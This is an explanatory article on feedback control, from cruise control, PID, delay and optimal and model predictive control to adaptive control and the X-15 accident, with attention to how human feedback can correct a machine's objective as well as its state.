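# From Error Signals to Human Feedback in Learning-Based Autonomous Systems

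## Feedback loops and the two things feedback can correct

An autonomous machine, such as a warehouse robot, a self-driving car or a motorised leg brace, relies on a feedback loop, in which something measures or judges the result of an action and the machine uses that measurement or judgment to help choose its next one. For most of the history of automation, the feedback was a physical measurement, and an engineer had decided in advance what the machine was to achieve. Many machines that learn now also take feedback from people, who demonstrate a task, score or compare attempts at it, or correct the machine while it works. This human feedback can include information about what the machine should aim for, which a speedometer or thermometer cannot supply.

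### A car at 20 metres per second

Cruise control is a standard teaching example of feedback. Caltech's *Cruise control* dates its commercial introduction to 1958, as an option on the Chrysler Imperial. Suppose a driver sets it to 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour. This is the setpoint, the value at which the system should hold a measured quantity. In the version that Bober, Tsai and Masory describe in *Control Systems*, a sensor inside the transmission measures the car's speed. The controller, the rule that turns measurements into actions, subtracts the measured speed from the setpoint to get the error signal. At 18 m/s the error is 2 m/s, and the controller commands more fuel. The throttle and engine are the actuator, which turns this command into force at the wheels. The speed changes, the sensor measures it again, and the cycle repeats.

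How much the speed changes depends on the dynamics, meaning the way the state of the system responds to actions and outside influences. Here the state is the speed, and Newton's second law gives the dynamics as m × dv/dt = F − D, where m is the car's mass, v its speed, F the driving force and D the combined resistance of slope, rolling friction and air. A hill or a headwind is a disturbance, an influence that the controller did not cause. On a 4 per cent climb, gravity pulls a 1,500 kg car back with about 590 newtons, and with the throttle unchanged the car starts to lose about 0.4 m/s every second. The controller can correct for the slope without measuring it, because it responds to the falling speed.

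Because the loop responds to results, it can work even when much about the car is unknown. Caltech's example uses a controller that responds to the present error and to the error accumulated so far (two of the three terms of PID control, the most common design in industry). The car's mass varies by a factor of three, as it might with more passengers or a trailer, and in every case the car reaches the desired speed within about five seconds. By contrast, *Introduction to Control Systems* gives an electric toaster as an example of open-loop control, since it heats for the time set on the dial without measuring the bread.

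If the instruction is instead "drive comfortably", it is hard to say what the error signal would be. An accelerometer can measure how hard the car brakes, and a computer can work out the jerk, the rate at which the acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. Radar can measure the gap to the car ahead. These measurements are all related to comfort, but none of them measures it directly. An engineer could combine them in a formula, but would then have to decide how much lost speed is worth one avoided jolt, and a commuter who is late for work will give a different answer from a passenger who gets carsick. That number has to come from the passengers, who might drive the car themselves the way they like it driven, rate a few rides, say which of two rides was better, or touch the pedals when the car gets it wrong.

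### State and objective

A car travelling at 18 m/s when the driver has asked for 20 is in the wrong state. If the car holds exactly 20 past a school gate, its objective is wrong, because 20 is the wrong speed to ask for. The error signal can reveal only the first fault, because it measures the distance from the setpoint and reads zero whenever the car meets it, even if the setpoint is a poor choice. Better sensors and a faster controller will reduce the error without changing the setpoint, and may even make matters worse by holding the car more precisely to the wrong speed.

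Drivers often make both corrections, and cars have a separate control for each so that the two aren't confused. When a driver presses the accelerator to overtake, the car speeds up for a while, and then the cruise control brings it back to 20. The button that lowers the set speed changes the speed the car holds from then on.

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) considers a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee down to a table. The arm holds the mug higher than the person sitting there would like, so the person pushes it lower. Conventional controllers treat the push as a disturbance. The arm may yield, but it resumes its planned path once the person lets go, and the person has to push again. Losey and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence that the plan, and therefore the objective behind it, was wrong. In their model, the robot scores its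 behaviour by a weighted sum of features, such as how upright the mug is and how close it is to the table. The person knows the right weights, and the robot uses each push as an observation from which to estimate them. The same push then changes how the arm carries the mug even after the person lets go. However, someone who stumbles against the arm has expressed no preference, so a robot that learned from every bump would distort its estimate of the weights.

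Whether a correction changes the state or the objective depends on which loop one considers. Many machines have a fast inner loop that tracks commands and a slower outer loop that issues them. For example, a cruise control with radar lowers its own set speed behind a slow lorry. This gives the inner loop a new objective, while the outer loop is only correcting the state to meet its own objective of a safe gap. Setpoints can come from higher loops for several layers, but at the top a person has chosen the purpose of the whole system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists the inability to set or reset goals separately from the failure of the control loop in its account of how people can lose control of a system.

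### When the signal acts

Feedback also differs in when it takes effect. A motor controller in a robot arm may respond within milliseconds. A person's push comes a second or two after the fault that prompted it. Other signals take effect only on the next attempt or only during training. Losey and colleagues divide earlier research along these lines. In some methods, the robot infers a person's objective offline, from complete demonstrations, before it does the task. In others, a person corrects part of a movement and the robot does better on the next repetition. With their own method, the robot changes how it does the rest of the current task.

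Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. The survey *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* finds people involved in four phases of it: development, learning, evaluation and deployment. It treats the method as fundamentally one with people in the loop, even when the finished system runs alone. That reasonably describes how such systems are made, but it makes "human in the loop" a weak assurance for anyone near the machine. A robot's whole objective can come from human feedback, and there may still be nobody watching when it meets a situation its trainers never judged. Even if people were present, they couldn't take over the fastest loops, because a walking robot would fall if it waited for human feedback on each ankle adjustment.

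### Policies, costs, rewards and values

Machine learning has its own vocabulary for these things. A policy is a controller, usually a learned one: a rule that assigns an action to each situation. A cost function is a formula that scores states and actions and that the system should make small. A reward function is the same thing with the sign reversed, so that larger is better. For the comfortable car, one could write

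cost = (v − 20)² + w × j²

where v is the speed, j the jerk and w a weight. With w at zero this is plain cruise control. With a large w the car rides gently and lets its speed sag on hills. Sensors supply v and j. No instrument gives a reading of w, and most of the difficulty of "drive comfortably" is packed into that one letter (and into the features that the formula leaves out).

The word "reward" has a different origin from the engineer's "cost". *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces it to the psychology of animal learning, where Edward Thorndike's "law of effect" and later work on conditioning linked behaviour to its consequences. The mathematics of reinforcement learning came from optimal control, which looks for the actions that give the best total score over time.

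The total matters because a smooth moment now may mean hard braking later. A learning system therefore judges an action by the whole series of rewards that follows it, usually with the later ones discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ the one after that, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The discount factor is part of the objective because it sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Suppose the car makes ten decisions a second. With γ = 0.99, a reward ten seconds away still counts for about 37 per cent of its full value. With γ = 0.9, it counts for less than 0.003 per cent, so a red light ten seconds down the road would have almost no effect on the policy.

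A value function predicts this total from a given situation, assuming the system keeps following a particular policy. Immediate rewards can be high even when the value is low. For example, a car gliding towards a red light at 20 m/s collects good rewards from moment to moment, but its situation has a low value because it will soon have to make an emergency stop. By the Bellman equation, the value of a situation equals the next reward plus γ times the value of the next situation, averaged over what might happen. A program can use this relation to improve its predictions after each step, without waiting for the trip to end.

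These formulas all require a reward function. It can be a programmed reward, which a designer writes and computes from sensors or a simulator, or a reward model, which a computer fits to human judgments. Lambert and colleagues warn that the mathematics was developed for programmed rewards. It assumes that the same action in the same state always earns the same score, but people's preferences drift. It also suits tasks in which the formula itself defines the best behaviour, such as using the least energy. "Value" in the Bellman equation means a predicted sum, not a moral value.

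### Governors, amplifiers and helmsmen

Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control* begins with the float valves that Greek and Arab engineers used to regulate water clocks and oil lamps. In the early seventeenth century, Cornelius Drebbel built a furnace in which a thermometer operated a valve in the flue. The two kinds of correction were already separate in this furnace, since the valve corrected the state (the current temperature) and a person could correct the objective (the temperature to be held) by turning screws.

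The best-known early feedback device is the centrifugal governor. Millers used spinning weights to sense the speed of their millstones, and at the end of the 1780s Matthew Boulton and James Watt fitted a similar mechanism to the steam engine. As the engine speeds up, the weights swing outwards and a linkage closes the throttle. Governors had faults that occupied engineers for a century. They could not fully restore the speed after a change of load, and friction could cause "hunting", in which the speed swings up and down around its target. In 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked out the conditions under which a simple model of an engine and its governor would stay stable.

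Telephone engineers came to feedback through a different problem. Long-distance calls passed through many vacuum-tube amplifiers, and each one added distortion. The gain of each amplifier, the factor by which it strengthened the signal, also drifted with the supply voltage, the temperature and the age of the tubes. According to Kline's *Harold Black and the Negative-Feedback Amplifier*, Black, a young engineer at Bell Labs, thought of a remedy on the ferry to work on 2 August 1927 and wrote it on a page of his newspaper. He proposed feeding part of the output back into the input in opposite phase, which would lower the gain but make it steadier. If A is the amplifier's own gain and β is the fraction of the output that returns to the input, the overall gain is A/(1 + Aβ). With β = 0.01, the overall gain is 99.0 when A is 10,000, and it falls only to 98.0 when aging tubes have halved A. The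 idea ran against established theory, and the patent office did not accept it until 1937.

The number β determines the amplifier's gain and comes from simple passive components that barely change. If Black had wired in a β of 0.02 by mistake, the amplifier would have held a gain of about 50 just as steadily. Feedback could compensate for bad tubes, as it does for an unknown trailer behind the car, but not for a wrong β.

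People were part of these systems from the start, before machine learning, as operators, tuners and models to copy. Elmer Sperry's ship autopilot, developed before the First World War, had an outer loop that sensed the heading with a gyrocompass and an inner loop that drove the steering engine. Sperry added a device that imitated how an experienced helmsman eases the wheel before the ship has finished turning. Bissell notes that manually controlled anti-aircraft guns could need as many as 14 operators to find a plane, predict its path, and aim and fire. Much of the wartime work on automatic control aimed to remove people from that process.

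Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on the prediction part of the problem. In his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, he recalls that designers had to describe the human gun-pointer mathematically because the operator was a working part of the apparatus. This led to treating human movement as feedback too, since a person reaching for a pencil continually reduces the distance still to go. Wiener and his colleague Julian Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any illness made patients overshoot and oscillate like a hunting governor. Rosenblueth named purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum. Wiener took the word "cybernetics" from the Greek for steersman, and one of his examples is a driver on an icy road who gives the wheel small, quick turns to find out how slippery the surface is. These turns let the driver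 learn the car's dynamics before a real skid.

### Wiener's warning

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) turned from how machines pursue a purpose to who supplies it. He describes a checkers program that stopped from time to time to review its past games and adjust the weights it gave to features of the board. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it. This early example of learning between trials shows that a program can learn without revising its objective. The program changed how it evaluated positions but could not change its goal of winning.

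In checkers that does no harm. Wiener worried about a factory ordered to make as many bottles as possible, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Measured by the number of bottles it makes, the factory is performing very well. Wiener wrote that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

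People often quote Wiener's warning that we should be sure of the purpose we put into a machine, but they leave out its condition, which is that the machine acts too fast for us to get the information we need to intervene. Wiener thought an off switch was not enough, because operators need that information in time to act on it, and people are slow. He compared the operators of a fast machine to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they get no feedback about the position of their limbs. He therefore considered two remedies, stating the purpose better at the outset and finding out sooner if it was wrong. Human feedback in learning systems attempts both, though it is still limited by how slowly people respond.

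Control theorists have recently begun to describe these methods as part of their own field. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) treats reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chatbots on people's judgments of their answers, as a control loop: the language model is the system, human feedback is the signal and reinforcement learning is the controller. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) places the loop one level up, where the reward model regulates the policy, so the reward model's accuracy and coverage limit how well the loop can work. The second description fits better because people's judgments define the target, so a faulty judgment changes the target itself. A faulty thermometer, by contrast, gives a wrong reading of a room's temperature without changing the temperature its owner wants.

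## Control from measured error and a designed cost

A speedometer gives a controller one number to work with, the error. The controller can respond to the error's present size, to the total that has built up, and to how fast it is changing. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller adds the three responses together:

u = kp × e + ki × (accumulated e) + kd × (rate of change of e)

Here e is the error, u is the action, and kp, ki and kd are gains that an engineer sets. The method is more than a century old and still dominates. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a 2002 survey of over 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, 97 per cent of which used PID. *The people behind feedback and machines* (2026), a review of the field's leading scholars, reports that the overwhelming majority of controllers in the process industries still use it.

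### Present, accumulated and predicted error

In a simplified model of a car, the speed v changes at the rate −0.1v + u, in metres per second every second, where −0.1v is drag and u is the push from the engine. The setpoint is 20 m/s, and a purely proportional controller sets u = 0.4 × error. At 10 m/s, the error is 10, the push is 4 and the drag is 1, so the car gains 3 m/s every second. As the car speeds up, the push shrinks and the drag grows until both equal 1.6 at 16 m/s, so the car settles 4 m/s below the setpoint.

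A proportional controller pushes only when there is an error, so it can't hold the car at 20 m/s, where the error is zero but drag requires a steady push of 2. On a hill, the car settles at 15 m/s, where a push of 2 balances 1.5 of drag and 0.5 from the slope.

A higher gain reduces the gap but does not eliminate it. With kp at 2 instead of 0.4, the car reaches about 19 m/s on the flat. In many machines a high gain also causes oscillation. Åström and Murray show this on a test process made of three identical lags in series. Gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 50, 33 and 17 per cent, and a gain of 8 makes the loop unstable. Another remedy is to add the missing push of 2 as a constant, which works on the flat. On the hill, however, the car slows to 19 m/s, because the constant is right for only one load. In early controllers, an operator adjusted this constant by hand.

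Integral action sets the constant automatically. The accumulated speed error is the distance the car has fallen behind an imaginary car that held 20 m/s throughout. With ki at 0.05, the integral term supplies the required push of 2 once the car is 40 metres behind. On the hill it must supply 2.5, so the car falls back another 10 metres and then returns to 20 m/s.

If the car settles at a steady speed with a steady push, the accumulated error must have stopped changing, so the error must be zero. This proof does not depend on the car's mass, the drag or the slope, which is why Åström and Murray mention the name "the magic of integral action". It does assume that a steady state exists. If ki is too high, the speed swings around the setpoint, and if the hill is too steep for the engine, the car cannot hold 20 m/s.

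Åström and Murray simulate a car on such a hill with a 6-degree slope. The throttle stays fully open, so the measured speed no longer affects the engine and the loop is effectively open. Meanwhile, the integral term keeps accumulating error. The car returns to its set speed 20 seconds after the hill begins, but by then the integral term is so large that the throttle remains fully open and the car overshoots. It takes another 15 seconds to settle. Engineers call this windup. The usual fix feeds the difference between the commanded and actual throttle back into the integral term, which stops that term from growing while the throttle is at its limit.

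The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. Together with the proportional term, it makes the controller act on a forecast of the error, obtained by extending the error's current slope a short time ahead. If the error is 4 m/s and falling by 1 m/s every second, a controller with a forecast time of one second responds as if the error were 3 m/s. It therefore weakens its correction early, which reduces overshoot in machines that tend to swing, such as robot arms.

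The derivative term amplifies sensor noise. If two speed readings taken a hundredth of a second apart differ by 0.1 m/s only because the sensor is imprecise, the apparent rate of change is 10 m/s per second, as though the driver had braked very hard. Many engineers leave the term out. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler and turbine units in Guangdong, in which 94.4 per cent of the controllers used only proportional and integral action and 3.7 per cent used all three terms.

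### Delay, and a person as the controller

The simplified car has no delay, and under proportional control it never becomes unstable, however high the gain. Real loops have delays because sensing, computing and moving take time. In the simplest loop that shows the effect of delay, a deviation x changes at a rate of −K times its value τ seconds ago, where K is the strength of the correction. If K is 5 per second, a deviation of 1 cm produces a correcting movement of 5 cm per second. Berezansky and Braverman (2016) state in *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a non-delay term* that this loop is stable only if Kτ is positive and less than π/2, or about 1.57.

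To see where the limit comes from, suppose x swings steadily from side to side and the delay is exactly a quarter of a cycle. When x passes through zero, the controller is responding to the previous peak, so it pushes hardest when no push is needed. When x reaches the far side, the controller is responding to the zero crossing, so it does nothing. x therefore keeps swinging equally far to each side indefinitely. Mathematically, x = cos(Kt) solves the equation when Kτ = π/2. A stronger correction or a longer delay makes each swing larger than the last. When Kτ is below 1/e (about 0.37), the deviation can die away without oscillating.

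A human controller responds to error after a delay, which Rabiee, Mousavi and colleagues (2023) estimated in *The Impact of Reference-Command Preview on Human-in-the-Loop Control Behavior*. They asked 44 people, in four groups, to turn a steering wheel so that a dot on a screen stayed level with a moving line. Each person did 40 one-minute trials over a week. The researchers fitted a mathematical controller to every trial. The delay in the part that responded to error averaged 266, 275, 288 and 294 milliseconds in the four groups and showed no trend with practice.

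With these values, the formula gives an upper limit on K of 5.3 to 5.9 per second. A person who corrects more strongly than that will overshoot by more each time, in swings of a little over a second. To avoid oscillation altogether, K has to stay below about 1.3 per second. For a motor controller with a delay of 10 milliseconds, the formula's upper limit is 157 per second.

These figures are estimates, since a person steering is more complicated than one equation. The equation is still a reasonable approximation because people adapt to the machine they are controlling. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on human control present the "crossover model" of McRuer and colleagues, which treats person and machine as a single system. Over the frequencies that determine stability, this system behaves like a gain, a delay and an integrator, which is the loop described above. The person anticipates more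 when the machine is sluggish and less when it responds directly, so the combined behavior stays much the same. According to *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020), the delay includes lags in the nerves and muscles as well as reaction time.

People can drive at speed despite this delay because they see the road ahead. In an experiment by Rabiee and colleagues, one group could not see where the line would go next. By the last trial, that group's average error was only 6 per cent lower than if they had left the wheel alone. For groups that could see the next 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, the error was 49, 57 and 54 per cent lower. With a one-second preview, the delay in the anticipatory part of people's steering fell to 23 milliseconds, while the delay in their response to errors did not change. People are therefore much better suited to an outer loop, where they choose a path or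 speed some way ahead, than to a fast inner loop.

### From a setpoint to a cost

PID gains determine a machine's behaviour only indirectly, so an engineer who wants a gentler ride has to try several combinations and look at the results. With the linear-quadratic regulator, the engineer instead defines good behaviour through a cost function and calculates the controller from it. This method applies when the cost is a sum of squares and the dynamics are linear, meaning that the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action.

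A one-number example shows the whole method. Let s be the deviation from the target and a the action, with

next state = s + a

cost at each step = s² + r × a²

The controller should minimize the total cost over all future steps. The number r sets how much acting adds to that cost. When r is zero, the best action is a = −s, which removes the whole deviation at once. When r is high, large actions add a lot to the cost, so it is better to spread the correction over several steps.

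To find the best action, suppose that the lowest possible total cost from a state s is P × s² for some number P. The best action then minimises r × a² + P × (s + a)², the cost of the action plus the lowest total cost from the next state. Setting the derivative to zero gives a = −s × P/(r + P). With this action, the total cost from s equals P × s² only if P² = P + r. For r = 2, the positive solution is P = 2 and the best action is −s/2. For r = 12, it is P = 4 and the best action is −s/4.

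Starting from a deviation of 8, the controller with r = 2 produces deviations of 8, 4, 2 and 1, while the one with r = 12 produces 8, 6, 4.5 and 3.4. Each is optimal for its own cost, which the engineer set by choosing r. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version, in which the state and action are lists of numbers and two matrices "chosen by the designer" replace the weights. An engineer can also estimate r from the behaviour of someone who controls the machine well.

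In this example the engineer chose one number. A robot arm with seven joints has at least seven positions, seven speeds and seven motor commands to weigh against one another, and few people have an intuition for how heavily to penalize squared torque. In practice, engineers often tune these weights much as they tune PID gains, by trying values and watching how the machine behaves.

### Model predictive control

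The regulator's formula has no place for limits. It would ask for half the deviation back even if the motor could not deliver it, or if the shortest way back led through a wall. Model predictive control (MPC) handles limits by planning ahead repeatedly. At every step, the controller

1. measures the current state;
2. uses a model of the dynamics to predict what different sequences of actions would do over a short horizon, such as the next few seconds;
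3. finds the sequence with the lowest total cost among those that keep the states and actions within their limits;
4. carries out only the first action, and then starts again from a new measurement.

This method is a form of feedback because it replans repeatedly. If a gust of wind pushes the car sideways, the next plan starts from the car's actual position. The method needs far more computing than PID, which is one reason it spread first in refineries and chemical plants, where processes change slowly enough to leave time for the calculations. It rarely replaces PID entirely. Åström and Murray describe the usual arrangement as a hierarchy, in which an advanced controller sends setpoints to PID loops connected directly to the sensors and valves.

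The horizon also affects the controller's action. In the example with r = 2, planning one step ahead gives an action of −s/3, two steps give −5s/11, and three steps give −21s/43, which is close to the long-run answer of −s/2. A short horizon makes the controller correct too little here, because it leaves out most of the future benefit of a correction. Engineers can compensate by adding a cost for the plan's final state. If that cost is 2s², the regulator's optimal total cost, even a one-step plan gives exactly −s/2.

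A short horizon can be dangerous when a controller must respect limits. A car travelling at 20 m/s whose brakes can slow it by at most 3 m/s per second needs 67 metres and almost seven seconds to stop. It covers 40 metres in two seconds, so a controller that plans two seconds ahead will not react to a red light 60 metres away. By the time the light is within the horizon, no sequence of actions satisfies the limits. A seven-second horizon would cover the whole stop, but it would require more computation and depend more on the model.

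MPC still needs someone to supply the cost function it optimises, and its weights raise the same difficulty as r. Some engineers now set the weights by asking people which of two results they prefer.

### What a stability guarantee proves

Engineers value these methods partly because they can often prove in advance that a controller will keep a system near its target. The standard tool is a Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, which assigns a number to every state, like the height of a ball in a bowl. The function must be zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must never increase while the controller is running. If such a function exists, a system that starts near the target stays near it. If the function strictly decreases everywhere except at the target, the system also returns to the target.

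For the regulator, solving the problem also gives the function. When r = 2, the optimal total cost is 2s², which takes the values 128, 32, 8 and 2 along the path 8, 4, 2, 1. The first drop, 96, equals the cost of the first step, 8² plus 2 × 4². Each step reduces the remaining cost by the cost of that step, so the remaining cost falls until the deviation is gone. Vernade and colleagues point out that optimality and stability go together in this case. In reinforcement learning terms, the optimal total cost is a value function with its sign reversed.

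There is no general method for finding a Lyapunov function outside such well-behaved cases. Vernade and colleagues call the search hard work that demands skill and experience, and they count thousands of papers on it in adaptive control alone.

A stability guarantee assumes that the model of the dynamics is correct, that the controller receives a usable measurement of the state, and that the system starts in the region where someone has checked the conditions. It also doesn't show that the target is a good one. The proportional cruise control that settles at 16 m/s when the driver asked for 20 has a valid Lyapunov function, (v − 16)², which shrinks from any starting speed. This proves that the car will always return to 16 m/s.

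### When the model is wrong by a known amount

No model is exact, and a controller designed tightly around one can fail on the real machine. Methods from the 1960s and 1970s, including the linear-quadratic regulator, did not explicitly account for model error, and robust control grew out of criticism of them in the late 1970s. In robust control, the engineer specifies a range of models that should cover the machine's true behavior and designs a controller that works for every model in the range.

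In the one-number example, suppose the next state is really s + b × a, but the model assumes b = 1. The table compares three weights when the model is right (b = 1) and when an action has three times the effect the model predicts (b = 3), which could happen if an engineer greatly underestimated a motor's power.

| Weight r | Share of the deviation corrected | Deviation left after one step, b = 1 | Deviation left after one step, b = 3 | Stable for positive b below |
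|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | none | twice as much, on the other side | 2 |
| 2 | half | half | half, on the other side | 4 |
| 12 | a quarter | three quarters | a quarter | 8 |

The controller with r = 0 works perfectly on the model but is the first to fail on the real machine. If the engineer can guarantee that b lies between 0.5 and 3, then with r = 2 the square of the deviation falls by at least 44 per cent at every step, even if b changes between steps. The squared deviation is therefore a single Lyapunov function for the whole range. The guarantee matters because b can also be negative. When a driver reverses with a trailer, for example, turning the wheel to the right first sends the trailer to the left, and all the controllers in the table would make the deviation grow.

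Delay and model error make each other's effects worse. In *Virtual stick balancing*, Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019) analyse a controller that keeps a stick upright by responding, after a delay τ, to its angle and to how fast it is tipping. Shorter sticks fall faster, and the shortest one this controller can balance is ¾gτ² long, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Doubling the delay therefore quadruples the minimum length. With a delay of about 0.3 seconds, they calculate a minimum of 0.71 metres if the gains are exact. If the gain on the angle may be off by 10 per cent, the controller can guarantee stability only for sticks longer than 1.67 metres, and if it may be off by 50 per cent, only for sticks longer than 6.4 metres.

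Kovacs and colleagues then used the formula to estimate the error in people's control. They had 27 novices balance a stick on a screen with a mouse and added delay in steps of 50 milliseconds. The length of the shortest stick people could balance did grow with the square of the delay. The researchers estimated from the steepness of this growth that people's control was off by at most 14 per cent on average if the whole error lay in judging the angle, or at most 40 per cent if it lay in judging the speed.

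A wider range gives more protection but makes the machine more cautious, because the design has to allow for a worst case that may never occur. Some researchers therefore replace the strict range with probabilities and accept a small chance of failure. Adaptive control instead estimates the unknown numbers while the machine runs. With any of these methods, the engineer has to know in advance which numbers are uncertain. In the example, that number was b, so the proof does not cover a loose sensor or a child running into the road.

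### Goals without a sensor or a weight

Åström and Murray give an example in which comfort is judged outside the mathematics of the design. They compare cruise control settings that differ in how strongly the throttle responds when the driver raises the set speed. At one extreme the throttle jumps almost to its limit and the car overshoots, while at the other the speed rises smoothly. Both settings bring the car to the same final speed and handle hills identically. Åström and Murray write that the smooth version has "clearly a much better drive comfort", which is probably right, but they judged this by looking at the response curves.

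Engineers often replace a goal like this with something they can measure. In a motorised leg brace, sensors can measure knee angle and motor torque, but not whether the wearer feels steady or pushed around. If the engineer uses low torque as a substitute for not being pushed around, the brace scores best when it is switched off, so the engineer has to add a term for useful support and a weight to balance the two. The wearer may be the only person who can tell whether the balance is right, but the error signal does not include the wearer's judgement.

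Leaving a consideration out of the cost is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. The cost for the comfortable car contains only speed and jerk, so a controller that minimises it would treat passing a cyclist at 30 centimetres and at 2 metres as equally good. An engineer who notices can add a limit of 1.5 metres, but then 1.49 metres is forbidden and 1.51 metres adds no penalty, although the cyclist's fear does not change abruptly at that distance. A smoother penalty would require the engineer to specify how much of the passengers' time to trade for a reduction in the cyclist's fear. Most drivers have never had to state that rate, even though they apply something like it whenever they overtake.

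## Learning unknown dynamics under a programmed objective

When a robot picks up a box of unknown weight, its dynamics change, and gains tuned for the empty gripper may no longer be suitable. A robust controller is designed in advance for a range of weights. A controller can instead learn how the machine responds, during operation or through trial and error beforehand. The designer still sets the goal, by specifying how the machine should respond or by writing a reward.

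### A gain that adjusts itself

In model-reference adaptive control, the designer describes the desired response with a small simulated system called a reference model. The controller compares the real machine with this simulation and adjusts its own gains to reduce the difference. The simplest case has one state and one unknown number:

machine: ẋ = ax + u

reference model: ẋₘ = −xₘ + r

action: u = −k̂x + r

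tracking error: e = x − xₘ

update: k̂ changes at the rate γex

A dot means a rate of change. The measured state is x, the command is r, and xₘ is the value x would have if the machine behaved as the designer wants. The number a is unknown. If it is positive, the machine is unstable on its own, like a stick balanced on a palm. The gain k̂ sets how hard the controller pushes back, and γ sets how fast k̂ changes. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor, which happens to share the symbol.)

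With this action, the machine follows ẋ = (a − k̂)x + r, which matches the reference model when k̂ = a + 1. If a is 2, k̂ should be 3. The controller can't calculate the right gain, but it can measure e and x. When x is positive and higher than it should be, the product ex is positive, so the gain rises and the controller pushes back harder.

A Lyapunov function shows that this works for every a. Let q be the gain error, k̂ − (a + 1). Subtracting the reference model from the machine gives ė = −e − qx, so the tracking error would die away by itself if the gain were right. Now take

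V = ½e² + q²/(2γ)

which combines the two errors. Its first term changes at the rate −e² − qex. Its second term changes at the rate +qex, because the update rule moves k̂ at the rate γex. The products cancel, and V changes at the rate −e². It therefore never increases, whatever the value of a.

Since V can't fall below zero, the total of e² over all time can't exceed the value V had at the start. An error that kept coming back would eventually exceed that total, so e must shrink to zero. (The argument also needs e to change at a limited speed, which it does as long as the command is bounded.)

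This proof doesn't show that q goes to zero. Suppose a = 2, γ = 1 and the command is zero, and the machine starts at x = 1.5 with a gain of 0, while the reference model rests at 0. The state first grows to 2.5, because the gain is still too low to stabilize it. It then falls to zero while the gain climbs to 4.5. The right gain was 3, but the update rule stops changing the gain once x and e are both zero. The proof doesn't rule out the early growth either, which could be serious in an aircraft.

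A constant command other than zero would have revealed the right gain. With x held at r, any remaining gain error would push x away from the reference model and restart the learning. Engineers call a signal persistently exciting if it keeps supplying the information needed for learning. The more unknown numbers there are, the more ways the signal has to vary. A controller must probe the machine to learn about it, for example by rocking an aircraft, but must also be cautious enough to keep it steady. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces this conflict to Alexander Feldbaum's work on "dual control" around 1960. Vernade and colleagues consider it an achievement of the field that many adaptive controllers can track their target without such probing, because they learn only as much as the task requires.

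### The X-15 accident

Engineers flew adaptive controllers before they had proofs of stability. In the 1950s they needed autopilots for aircraft whose response changed greatly with speed and altitude, and a fixed set of gains suited only part of that range. An early method, the MIT rule of 1958, adjusted each parameter in the direction that reduced the squared error. Controllers using this rule could become unstable, so researchers in the 1960s turned to Lyapunov functions.

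The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. One of the three built, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, explains that the controller compared the aircraft's turning rates with those of a reference model and multiplied the difference by an adjustable gain. It raised the gain until it detected the oscillations that precede instability, and then lowered it. This kept the gain as high as possible throughout the flight. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the two fixed-gain aircraft, especially on re-entry, when conditions changed fastest.

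On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 on a planned climb to about 250,000 feet (76 kilometres). According to Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, a motor in a wing-tip experiment began to arc one minute after launch and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The aircraft drifted sideways and entered a spin. Adams recovered from the spin after three turns, but the aircraft was then in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate, swinging the control surfaces to their limits at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams was killed.

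The MH-96 had no stability proof, so the accident does not contradict the argument above, but it shows the danger of a rule that keeps the gain near the edge of instability. Engineers knew that the controller tended to oscillate at or near its maximum gain, and Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the forces from these oscillations. However, they trace the start of the accident to the electrical fault and think the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of trouble. Adams was also reading an instrument that had two display modes, and he had not switched off the adaptive controller when he took over manually. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the first and only loss of crew on an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

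Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight with one control surface 80 per cent less effective. The simulated MH-96 lost control in much the same way, while a modern adaptive controller recovered and completed the manoeuvre. The modern controller accounted for the limits of the control surfaces and did not adapt in response to the error they caused, which resembles the usual cure for integral windup. Dydek and colleagues conclude that present-day methods would have made every X-15 flight safe. The simulation cannot support that conclusion, because it used a PID controller in place of the pilot and included no misleading instrument or mistaken ground crew.

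### Hidden dynamics and drifting gains

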